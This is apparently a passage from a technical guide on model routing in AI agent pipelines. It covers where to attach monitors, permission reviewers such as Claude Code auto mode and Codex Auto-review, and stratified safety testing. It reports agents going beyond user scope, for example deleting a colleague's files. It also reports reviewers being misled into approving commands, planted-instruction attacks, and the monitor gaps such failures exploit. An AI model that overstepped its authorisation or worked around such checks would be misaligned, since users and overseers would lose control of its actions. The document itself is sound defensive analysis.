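The correction raised the estimated cost of the short-reply set from $2.87 to about $6.50 per thousand requests. Much of the earlier saving had come from sending substantial work to the cheapest model. When a router's costs fall, an overseer should check whether it has started misclassifying approvals.

LiteLLM now gives its classifier three earlier messages by default, but it cuts each to 200 characters and leaves out tool results. It also leaves out the assistant's messages unless the deployer includes them. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete the old booking files?" and the user says yes, the classifier with default settings receives the yes and some of the user's earlier messages, but not the question. It also doesn't receive a warning that the user gave five messages ago.

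Another LiteLLM setting classifies only new requests from the user and skips the turns that continue the work. That saves classifier calls, but an agent may take forty steps after one request, and a dangerous step may come near the end. A deployer could instead route each step by the highest stakes the session has reached so far, but then one mention of an important file would keep the session on the expensive model to the end.

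### Where harmful requests go

Refusing a harmful request is another step that can look easy but matter a great deal. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock on harmful requests. The open-source routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to the strong model, compared with about 50% for random routing. The commercial routers sent 10% and 69.3%.

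In the main safety test, the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the plainly worded harmful requests, while the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with all of them. A router that sends 96% of harmful requests to Mistral-7B therefore removes most of the protection GPT-4o would provide. The same routing would matter much less if the weak model refused reliably.

The routers seemed to choose a model by topic. The three open-source routers sent between 92% and 100% of simple programming exercises to GPT-4o, although Kassem and colleagues had chosen exercises that the weak model could do equally well. They suspect the routers' training data caused this, but their evidence is mixed.

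All the models in that test are now old. The more recent evaluations of AgentRouter, R2V and LiteLLM's router measured cost and quality, so they don't show whether newer routers handle harmful requests better. A deployer can test its own router by sending it a set of harmful requests and recording which model it picks, without having any model answer them.

Newer results suggest that a request's difficulty is still hard to judge from the request alone. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared two routers with a control that shuffled the choice of model among requests at the same total cost. With savings of about 58%, the router that sorted requests by meaning answered 82 of 90 exact-match questions correctly, and the one that applied hand-written complexity rules answered 71. The rule-based router did not perform significantly better than the shuffle.

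### Guarantees on the cheap branch

A deployer who can't predict individual failures may still be able to limit their rate. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) does this with a conformal gate, a router that sets its threshold by a statistical test. The deployer first runs both models on requests with known answers and records a failure wherever the cheap model is wrong and the strong one is right. A simple classifier learns to score how safe each request is for the cheap model. The method then uses a separate set of examples to find the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate below a chosen limit, with a margin for sampling error. Requests that score above the threshold go to the cheap model. If no threshold qualifies, all requests go to the strong model.

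The guarantee is that, at a chosen confidence level, such as 90%, the failure rate among requests sent to the cheap model is below the limit. It holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier sends fewer requests to the cheap model. However, it requires future requests to resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, with the failure rate limited to 20%, the gate sent 90.3% of requests to the cheap model. The failure rate was 19.1% and the saving was 87%. On school mathematics, with a limit of 30%, the gate sent only 36.7% of requests to the cheap model, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way, without the statistical margin, sent 59.6% and exceeded the limit, with a failure rate of 31.7%.

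Limits of 20% and 30% are far too loose for deleting files or issuing refunds, and stricter ones are much harder to meet. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, derive a condition for when a limit is achievable. Let π be the share of all requests that are safe for the cheap model, and α the limit. If the gate passes a share T of the safe requests and a share F of the unsafe ones, the failure rate among those it passes is

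(1 − π)F / [(1 − π)F + πT].

Keeping this at or below α requires

T / F ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

In the general-knowledge test, π was 0.784. With a limit of 20%, the gate had to pass safe requests at least 1.1 times as readily as unsafe ones. The minimum ratio rises to 5.2 for a limit of 5% and 27 for 1%. Uddin and Bauer think a gate as simple as theirs typically can't achieve a ratio above 2.

A stricter limit also takes more examples to establish. If the true failure rate equals the limit α, the chance of seeing no failures in n examples is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 90% confidence, that chance must be at most 10%. This takes 45 examples without a failure for a limit of 5%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%, and more if any of them fail.

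A pipeline can meet a limit on its average failure rate and still fail often on the steps that matter most. Suppose a gate sends 10,000 steps to the cheap model under a 5% limit, which allows 500 failures. If 100 of those steps are irreversible, the cheap model can get 40 of them wrong and still meet the limit.

| Steps sent to the cheap model | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
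| Reversible | 9,900 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Irreversible | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |

The overall rate is less than half the limit, so a dashboard would show a healthy system. The reversible steps could produce another 260 failures before the total reached 500. Uddin and Bauer warn that some groups of requests can exceed the limit while the overall rate stays within it. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) describes a related method that limits the error rate across all requests, including those the large model answers. Its routing experiment counts every wrong answer equally, so the same arithmetic applies.

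The natural remedy is to set a separate limit for irreversible steps and calibrate it on those steps alone. A 1% limit requires at least 230 clean examples. If one step in a hundred is irreversible, the deployer needs about 23,000 steps of past work to find them, and must run both models on each one in a sandbox, a copy of the system where a wrong deletion does no damage. The assumption that future requests resemble past ones is also less reliable for agents, because each action by the cheap model changes the situation at the next step. With so few examples and such a large possible loss, sending every irreversible step to the strong model may be simpler than proving that the cheap one is good enough.

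### A learned score or a fixed rule

A rule of that kind needs a list of which actions count. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sort an agent's tools into three levels of risk:

- low, for tools that only read or summarise
- medium, for reversible changes such as moving a file or saving a draft
- high, for actions that can't be undone, that outsiders can see or that transfer something of value, such as deleting records, sending email or paying

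Two people labelled the tools independently, and any tool in doubt received the higher label. Iyer and Babu use the labels to hide risky tools from an agent until it is authorised to use them, but a deployer could use the same labels to decide which steps need a strong model.

A router that runs before the cheap model can't reliably apply a rule that depends on the model's proposed action, because the model hasn't proposed one yet. The harness can apply the rule by holding the cheap model's tool call before execution and asking the strong model to confirm or replace it. Keyword rules in a router don't achieve the same thing. LiteLLM lets deployers combine such rules with a learned classifier, but the rules match keywords in the user's message, and a user who writes "tidy up the server" may never mention deletion.

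Anyone can read a fixed rule before deployment and test it with a few sample calls. Because the rule depends on the proposed action, it still works when the cheap model is confidently wrong or the conversation is long. Anthropic's consult-before-writing rule follows the same principle, though it relies on the executor to obey a prompt.

The cost depends on how many steps the deployer's rule sends to the strong model. If a strong step costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, having the strong model review the 1% of steps that are irreversible raises the bill by 20%. If it instead reviews every state-changing action, and those make up a quarter of all steps, the bill is six times as high. Both figures ignore caching, which would make each review relatively more expensive.

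Rules based on the type of action also have gaps. A general command-line tool can list a directory or erase it, so labeling the tool isn't enough and the harness has to inspect each command. Iyer and Babu note that a tool which is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others, which their labels don't capture. In the date bug, the agent makes the decisive choice while reading, without using a risky tool. By the time the harness holds the edit, the strong model is reviewing a neat patch that may be in the wrong place.

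A learned score may catch that kind of step. R2V's router responds to signs that a task is going badly, whatever the next action is, and it can find patterns that nobody thought to write down. But learned scores depend on their training data. AgentRouter's accuracy fell by 6–9% on agents built with an unfamiliar software framework, and it needs retraining whenever the set of models changes. When a score misses a step, the deployer may be unable to explain why, beyond saying that the score was too low.

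For most deployers, the best choice is probably to use both a list of actions that always go to the strong model and a risk score. The harness sends a step to the strong model if the action is on the list or the score is above the threshold, so a listed action goes there even if its score is low. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, argues for keeping the estimate separate from the policy that acts on it, so that after a failure an investigator can tell whether the estimate was wrong, the policy was wrong, or the model carried out a sound decision badly. Those causes are hard to separate when a single model call both assesses the step and acts on it.

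The log should then record the score, the rule that applied and the model the score alone would have chosen. LiteLLM does something similar when another check overrides its classifier, recording the tier the classifier first picked. These records also show whether escalations are useful. If the strong model has reviewed 300 deletions and changed none of them, the cheap model may be reliable at deletions, or the strong one may be approving whatever it receives. The deployer can find out which by planting a few wrong deletions in a sandbox and counting how many the strong model stops.

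## Choosing where to attach monitoring

A deployer also needs a monitor, which is a program, model or person that reads what the pipeline does in live use while there is still time to intervene. The monitor's attachment point is the place in the pipeline where it can read what passes through and either raise an alarm or block it.

In a larger version of the date bug, the agent has to repair the code and correct the bookings that the bug has already damaged. The task takes 200 steps. A strong model handles three of them: a plan at the start, a diagnosis partway through and a review near the end. Eight other steps are state-changing actions. Five edit files in the project, one rewrites the dates in a table that has a backup, one deletes a table of old records that has no backup, and one emails the affected customers. The deletion and the email are irreversible. The remaining 189 steps are searches,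 file reads and test runs by the cheap model.

A reviewer who reads 5% of the steps at random reads 10 of them. The chance that those 10 include none of the three strong-model calls is

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) = 0.857,

or about 86%. The sample misses both irreversible actions 90% of the time. A reviewer who instead reads the three strong-model calls and the eight state-changing actions has 11 steps to read, which is about the same work, and misses none of them. In practice the reviewer will open some neighbouring steps too, because an edit makes little sense without the diagnosis that led to it.

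### Five places to attach a monitor

| Attachment point | What a monitor can read there | What it misses | Checks in the example | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing decision | The request, the risk score and the model chosen | What the chosen model then does | 200 if the router works by step, 1 if by session | Whoever operates the router |
| Strong model's call | The transcript it received and its answer | Whether the cheap model follows the answer | 3, each with a long transcript | The model's supplier, and the deployer if the answer is readable |
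| Handoff | What one model passed to the next | Errors that both models share, and anything that happens later | 6, one each way for every strong-model call | Whoever operates the harness |
| State-changing action | The exact command, before it takes effect | Choices made while reading, and effects hidden in code that the command runs | 8 | Whoever operates the harness or the tool |
| Finished result | The patch, the test results and the closing message | Side effects, near misses and the route taken | 1 | Anyone who receives the result |

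Monitoring takes the least effort at the routing decision, which is also where a missing escalation is easiest to spot. A simple program can count how many steps go to the strong model and flag a sudden drop, but the count doesn't show whether the plan was good.

Simple programs can also check the rest of the trace with almost no delay, but they may add very little. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one that stopped an agent after a second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The program took about 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model calls. But when the harness gave the agent proper descriptions of its tools, the program did worse than stopping the same share of answers at random.

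The strong model's three calls contain much of the judgement in the task. A monitor on those calls could detect a plan that never mentions the storage code, but it couldn't show whether the executor edited the file the advice named. If the strong model returns its advice encrypted, the deployer can't monitor that advice.

An instruction can gain or lose something when one model hands it to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes checks at both ends of a handoff to a subagent. The main agent's instruction looks to the subagent like a request from the user, so anything the main agent invented would appear to have the user's approval. The check before the handoff can therefore refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, a second check reads its full action history in case a web page or file hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, it only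 adds a warning for the main agent.

The state-changing action is the last point at which a monitor can prevent harm. Some evidence suggests that agents don't make up for a missing check by being more careful. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded agent tasks off at a risky moment and had 20 models write the next step. It then altered some scenarios so that nothing would review the action before it took effect, and 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Part of this effect is probably mechanical, since the same action is safer with a confirmation prompt. But the models could have asked for confirmation themselves.

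The finished result is easy to check, even for a customer, but by then the email has gone out. Shang and colleagues also argue that a final verdict of safe or unsafe does not show whether the agent recognised the risk. If the agent deletes the old records without checking for a backup, and nobody happens to need them, the result looks the same as it would after careful work.

### Most alarms are false

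Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a harmful decisive step, and a monitor detects 90% of such steps but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 tasks, it catches 0.9 harmful steps on average, and the number of false alarms depends on how many steps it checks.

| Steps checked per task | Steps checked in 1,000 tasks | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
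| All 200 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.04% |
| The 11 strong-model calls and state-changing actions | 11,000 | 110 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| The 2 irreversible actions | 2,000 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.3% |

The table assumes that the monitor always checks the harmful step. Even when it checks only 11 steps per task, under 1% of alarms are real. A person who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about nine hours per 1,000 tasks and would find at most one real problem. If the monitor checked all 200 steps, reviewing the alarms would take about 167 hours.

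People don't stay attentive when they have to review many routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial project, so they may have cared less than they would about their own code, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

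Better accuracy can solve the problem only if the improvement is very large. With 11 checks per task, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 12,000 for half the alarms to be real. The alternative is to make false alarms less disruptive. If a monitor blocks an action and the agent tries another way, a false alarm causes one retry and nobody has to look at it.

### Reviewers that approve or block actions

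Claude Code's auto mode works on this principle. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without a check. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, generally go to a classifier, which at launch ran on Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

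Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

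The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong, and tool results, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a table name returned by a database query from one the agent guessed.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person how to proceed, or ends the session if nobody is available. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

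OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review (Guardian in its source code). Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The reviewer examines only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

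According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer also reads tool results and can run read-only checks, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. A company can write its own section of the review policy, and that section overrides anything an individual user sets. Codex keeps the review transcripts in a folder on the user's machine by default, so someone who oversees many users will have to collect them from each machine.

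Neither reviewer would normally examine the five file edits in the booking task, because they stay inside the project. If one of the edits changes the display code when the fault is in the storage code, neither reviewer would normally check that decisive mistake. Both reviewers should examine the email. Claude Code would normally check the deletion too, since it sends most shell commands to the classifier, but Codex would review it only if the database lay outside the sandbox.

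### What the error rates measure

The published error rates for these reviewers differ widely, so an overseer has to check what each test counted as an error. The vendors' own figures are fairly good. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results from a November test of three reviewers on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In the table, "missed" means the reviewer approved an action it should have stopped.

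| Reviewer | Test | Measured by | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach, and 10,000 ordinary calls | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Anthropic | 11% | Not given |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach, and requests that users had approved | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code | Operations tasks | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
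| Codex | Operations tasks | Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Operations tasks | Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |

The vendors tested actions that look dangerous, such as sending secrets to an outside server, while Yang and colleagues tested ordinary actions on the wrong objects. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent also deletes a colleague's files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. In 132 of the 143 cases where an agent went too far, the rule it broke was in neither the request nor any tool result, so a perfect reviewer might also have approved many of those actions.

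Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the task covered. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex over two runs, and all three reviewers wrongly blocked 2–3% of legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. Still, a line such as "delete only booking records created by the faulty release" takes almost no effort to write.

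Using a stronger model as the reviewer did much less. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Opus 5.5, refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. The Codex reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation. In one of the runs with the added sentence, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. An overseer who wants authorisation to be a firm requirement should test whether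 the reviewer enforces it.

Anthropic found a related weakness in its own review classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of user consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of how well models resist instructions planted in web pages and files. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The reviewers account for only part of this gap, because with no reviewer the average success rate was 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

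Both companies warn against relying on these tools alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the deletion in the booking task. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands and that it does not protect against harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

### Running the command before approving it

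A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the build will recreate, but in another the identical command deletes the source code and its history because of a configuration file in that project.

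The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container and holds back the output. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the network connections attempted. If the reviewer approves, the container keeps the new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, 6.7% of 682 tasks with a hidden danger ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool concealed the damage, the figures were 7.8% and 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

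Caper could safely test the deletion in the booking task if the database were inside the container. It couldn't safely test the email, because a sent message can't be recalled. Caper disables the network, so the reviewer would learn only that the command had tried to connect, and someone would still have to judge the message from its text.

### A weak model that watches a strong one

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) monitors a pipeline through the cheap model's internal state. Each layer of a language model converts every token it processes into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are public, can record these numbers. LEASH uses them to decide when a strong model should take over and to monitor the strong model afterwards.

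The agents in the experiment operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing in response to screenshots. A small open-weight model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 is the strong model. Opus 5 also acts as a manager, dividing the task into subgoals and checking screenshots for whether the agent has reached each subgoal.

Before live use, the weak model attempts a set of 99 reference tasks without escalation. LEASH records its final-layer hidden state at the end of the first prompt and at the end of every action. It labels the prompt states by whether the task succeeded, and the action states mainly by whether the manager considered the subgoal complete. For a new hidden state h, the risk score is

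u(h) = d²(h, past successes) − d²(h, past failures),

where d is the distance from h to the average of each group. This is a Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the states normally vary in each direction. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures than past successes.

LEASH applies the score at two gates. The first scores the prompt and can send the task to Opus before the weak model acts. The second scores every action the weak model takes. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that, on the reference tasks, a quarter would go to Opus immediately and a third of the rest would follow later, for a total of half. At the handoff, Opus receives the instruction, the current screenshot and up to six recent steps, with the weak model's reasoning cut to 200 characters per step. Opus then keeps control until the task ends.

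The weak model now becomes an observer. On Opus's first step and every third step after that, it reads the history, including what Opus has done, and writes the action it would take itself. LEASH doesn't execute this action or show it to Opus, and uses only the hidden state that produced it. If the score is above the 90th percentile of the reference steps' scores, LEASH discards the action Opus was about to take, asks Opus whether its approach is working, and has it choose again with more reasoning. LEASH can intervene up to six times in a task, but stops once two interventions have changed Opus's action.

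The test covered 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The table compares LEASH with escalating the same share of tasks at random.

| Cheap model | Success alone | Random escalation | LEASH | Tasks escalated | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% | $0.35 |
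| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% | $0.36 |

Opus alone completed 72.90% of the tasks at $0.5094 each. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH completed 73.66% at $0.4117 each, a saving of 19.2%. The success rates differ by only two tasks, which suggests equal performance at lower cost. The other three models were even cheaper but completed fewer tasks than Opus.

The evidence that monitoring helps is much weaker. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the success rate was 67.94% without monitoring and 73.66% with it, at an added cost of less than a cent per task.

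| What happened in the run with watching | Tasks | Completed with watching | Completed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus took over and LEASH intervened | 31 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Opus took over and LEASH did not intervene | 137 | 102 | 95 | +7 |
| The cheap model kept control | 94 | 71 | 68 | +3 |
| All | 262 | 193 | 178 | +15 |

Ten of the 15 extra successes came from tasks in which the observer never intervened, so observation can't have caused them. They probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, and the other five may too. On the 131 tasks that went to Opus in both runs, the number of successes differed by two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the intervention is "not causally isolated". Rerunning each of the 31 tasks many times, with and without the intervention, would give a much better estimate of its effect.

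The score itself is also a modest predictor. Wang and colleagues report that, for actions, it gave a higher risk to a step from a failed subgoal than to one from a successful subgoal 61% of the time with Nemotron-3 and 58% with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 50% for guessing. A preliminary check gave an inflated figure of 99.7% because steps from the same task appeared in both the data used to build the score and the data used to test it. If a vendor claims near-perfect accuracy for a monitor, the deployer should ask whether the test kept whole tasks separate.

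LEASH has two further limits for an overseer. Its score, like R2V's, predicts whether the agent will fail but doesn't account for the stakes. It also checks only every third step after the handoff, so if Opus were in control when the booking task reached the deletion, that step would have a one-in-three chance of being checked. A deployer could add a check before every irreversible action, but only if it hosts the cheap model itself, because the check needs the model's hidden states. These aren't available from a model such as Haiku, which Anthropic runs on its own servers.

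### When the monitor is routed too

Monitoring many steps with a large model is expensive, so designers also divide that work between a small and a large model. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with guard models, which label prompts and answers as harmful or safe. The small guard has about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the large one about 8 billion. A router, itself a small network, reads the small guard's final hidden state, much as LEASH does, and predicts whether the small guard is wrong and the large one right.

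On a test set of 1,689 answers, 282 of them harmful, only 5.27% of cases needed the large guard in this sense. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the corrected version of the paper, for which all experiments were rerun after a mistake in the input format.

| Guard | Harmful answers caught (of 282) | Harmless answers flagged (of 1,407) |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 187 | 89 |
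| Large guard alone | 175 | 37 |
| SafeRoute | 182 | 34 |
| Perfect router | 209 | 22 |

SafeRoute removes most of the false alarms, which is valuable because there are usually many. But it catches five fewer harmful answers than the small guard alone. A perfect router would have caught 22 more than the small guard, so the cases that matter most for safety make up about 1.3% of the set, and SafeRoute gains little from them. Lee and colleagues also measured the router's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a router based on the small guard's uncertainty.

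The monitor therefore has the same weakness as the pipeline it watches, because both rely on a cheap component to recognise the few hard cases that determine how well they work. Claude Code's two-stage classifier is a cascade with a similar gap, because a dangerous action that passes the quick check never reaches the careful one. For the two irreversible actions in the booking task, the deployer can avoid the problem by always running the strongest monitor, which adds two calls to a 200-step task.

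### Why some cheap steps still need reading

When a monitor misses something, it raises no alarm, so the deployer can't find these misses from the alarms alone. A fixed list of steps to monitor has the same problem, because it covers only the kinds of step that somebody expected to matter. It would leave out a routine search at step 12, for example, even if that search covered only the display code and so misled every later call to the strong model.

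A reviewer can cover this gap by reading one randomly chosen cheap step per task as well as the 11 fixed ones. If 1% of cheap steps have some fault, about ten will turn up over 1,000 tasks. If none do, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.3%, but with 189 cheap steps per task, that still allows more than one fault in every two tasks. Random reading is good at finding common faults nobody had thought of, but it has little chance of catching a single harmful step in 1,000 tasks.

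A program can also scan every step run by a cheap model for simple signs of trouble. Rombaut cites studies in which failed runs were 12–82% longer than successful ones and tended to repeat the same actions without adapting. The deployer can have a person read the runs that stand out, but should keep them separate from the random sample, since suspicious runs don't show how often ordinary ones go wrong. If the random sample keeps turning up searches that skip the storage code, the deployer should add the first search after each plan to the steps the reviewer always reads.

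## Testing the whole pipeline

Besides monitoring live tasks, a deployer has to test the pipeline before launch and after every change. Routing can cause these tests to miss high-stakes actions in four ways. Evaluators may test each model but not the router that chooses between them. They may average results over all traffic, so a high rate of harm among the few escalated requests barely affects the average. They may replay old logs, which can't show how a different model would have changed the later steps. Or their test requests may take different routes from real ones, so the tests measure the wrong model.

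### Testing the models but not the router

ChatGPT is a well-documented example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, describes a fast model called gpt-5-main, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, and a router that picks between them. It chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models take over. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the router's behaviour can change after a test.

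OpenAI scored the models separately. One test combined harmful requests with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

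On non-violent crime, gpt-5-main failed 13 times as often as the other model. If the router sends a share q of these requests to gpt-5-main, the combined failure rate is 0.5% + 6.1% × q, before any other safeguard acts. The card doesn't give q, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.6%.

The router may also determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as a high biological risk, and a two-stage monitor checks all traffic to that model and its mini version for dangerous biology. The card describes no such coverage for gpt-5-main, presumably because OpenAI considers it less capable. That may be reasonable, but testers can't tell whether the monitor would check a particular conversation unless they know which model the router sends it to.

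OpenAI also tested the finished product. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours across all its campaigns, some of which took place inside ChatGPT. Two outside groups spent two weeks using planted instructions to attack ChatGPT's connections to other services, and their 47 reports contained ten notable problems. But the card doesn't report how often the router sent a dangerous request to the weaker model, or break down any product result by route.

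The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A setting called Auto still routes each query, but the addendum scores only the two models in its title. GPT-5.1 Instant can also decide when to reason before answering, which adds a second decision within one of the routes. OpenAI mentions "routing to specific safer models" as a possible response if live measurements show problems. A router used that way is a safeguard, and testing the safer model alone can't measure how often the router sends it the conversations that need it.

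Later documents also organise their results by model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) labels GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking separately. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 Instant with earlier Instant models, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards, including several for GPT-6 models, and none of the titles named a router. These cards could still include a router test, but an overseer shouldn't assume that OpenAI has published one.

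GPT-6 Astra's card describes one safeguard that depends less on routing. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. The monitoring applies however a request reached Astra, but it misses any request that the router should have sent to Astra and didn't.

### When the average looks fine

Suppose a pipeline escalates 2% of its requests. Of these, 5% end in harm, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Over 100,000 requests, the results would look like this:

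| Requests | Number | Harmful outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Not escalated | 98,000 | 98 | 0.1% |
| All | 100,000 | 198 | 0.198% |

The average is about 0.2%, which many deployers would accept, but half of all the harm comes from 2% of the requests. An evaluator who draws 500 requests at random gets about ten escalated ones. The chance that a given request is both escalated and harmful is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, so the chance of finding no escalated harm in the sample is

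0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61.

The evaluator would miss the problem 61% of the time. If the evaluator instead tested 100 escalated requests, a fifth as many as in the first test, the chance of seeing no harm would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

The average harm rate can also fall while escalated requests become riskier. Suppose 2% of requests are escalated, and an update raises the harm rate among them from 5% to 7% but lowers it among the rest from 0.1% to 0.05%. The average falls from 0.198% to 0.189%, which a dashboard would show as a small improvement. Yet the escalated requests, which probably include the most serious ones, have become 40% more likely to end in harm.

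The remedy is stratified testing. The evaluator divides the requests into groups, tests enough from each group to measure its rate, and reports the rates separately. To get the overall rate, the evaluator multiplies each group's rate by its share of live traffic and adds the results.

The groups should combine the route with the stakes, because a high-stakes action that looks easy, such as deleting the old booking files, may stay with the cheap model. The evaluator needs to look hardest at high-stakes actions that the router didn't escalate.

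Rare groups need to be sampled deliberately. By the same calculation as for the conformal gate, it takes 299 clean results to claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. If the router escalates only 2% of requests, a random sample would need about 15,000 requests to include 299 escalated ones.

OpenAI ran into this problem with live traffic when it compared GPT-5.1 with the previous models in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. According to OpenAI, bad responses to users in distress were so rare, and the tests so small, that the results had wide error bars. It therefore also uses a set of difficult conversations built around past failures. These reveal weaknesses much more efficiently, but they can't show how often those weaknesses occur in ordinary use.

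### Why replayed logs mislead

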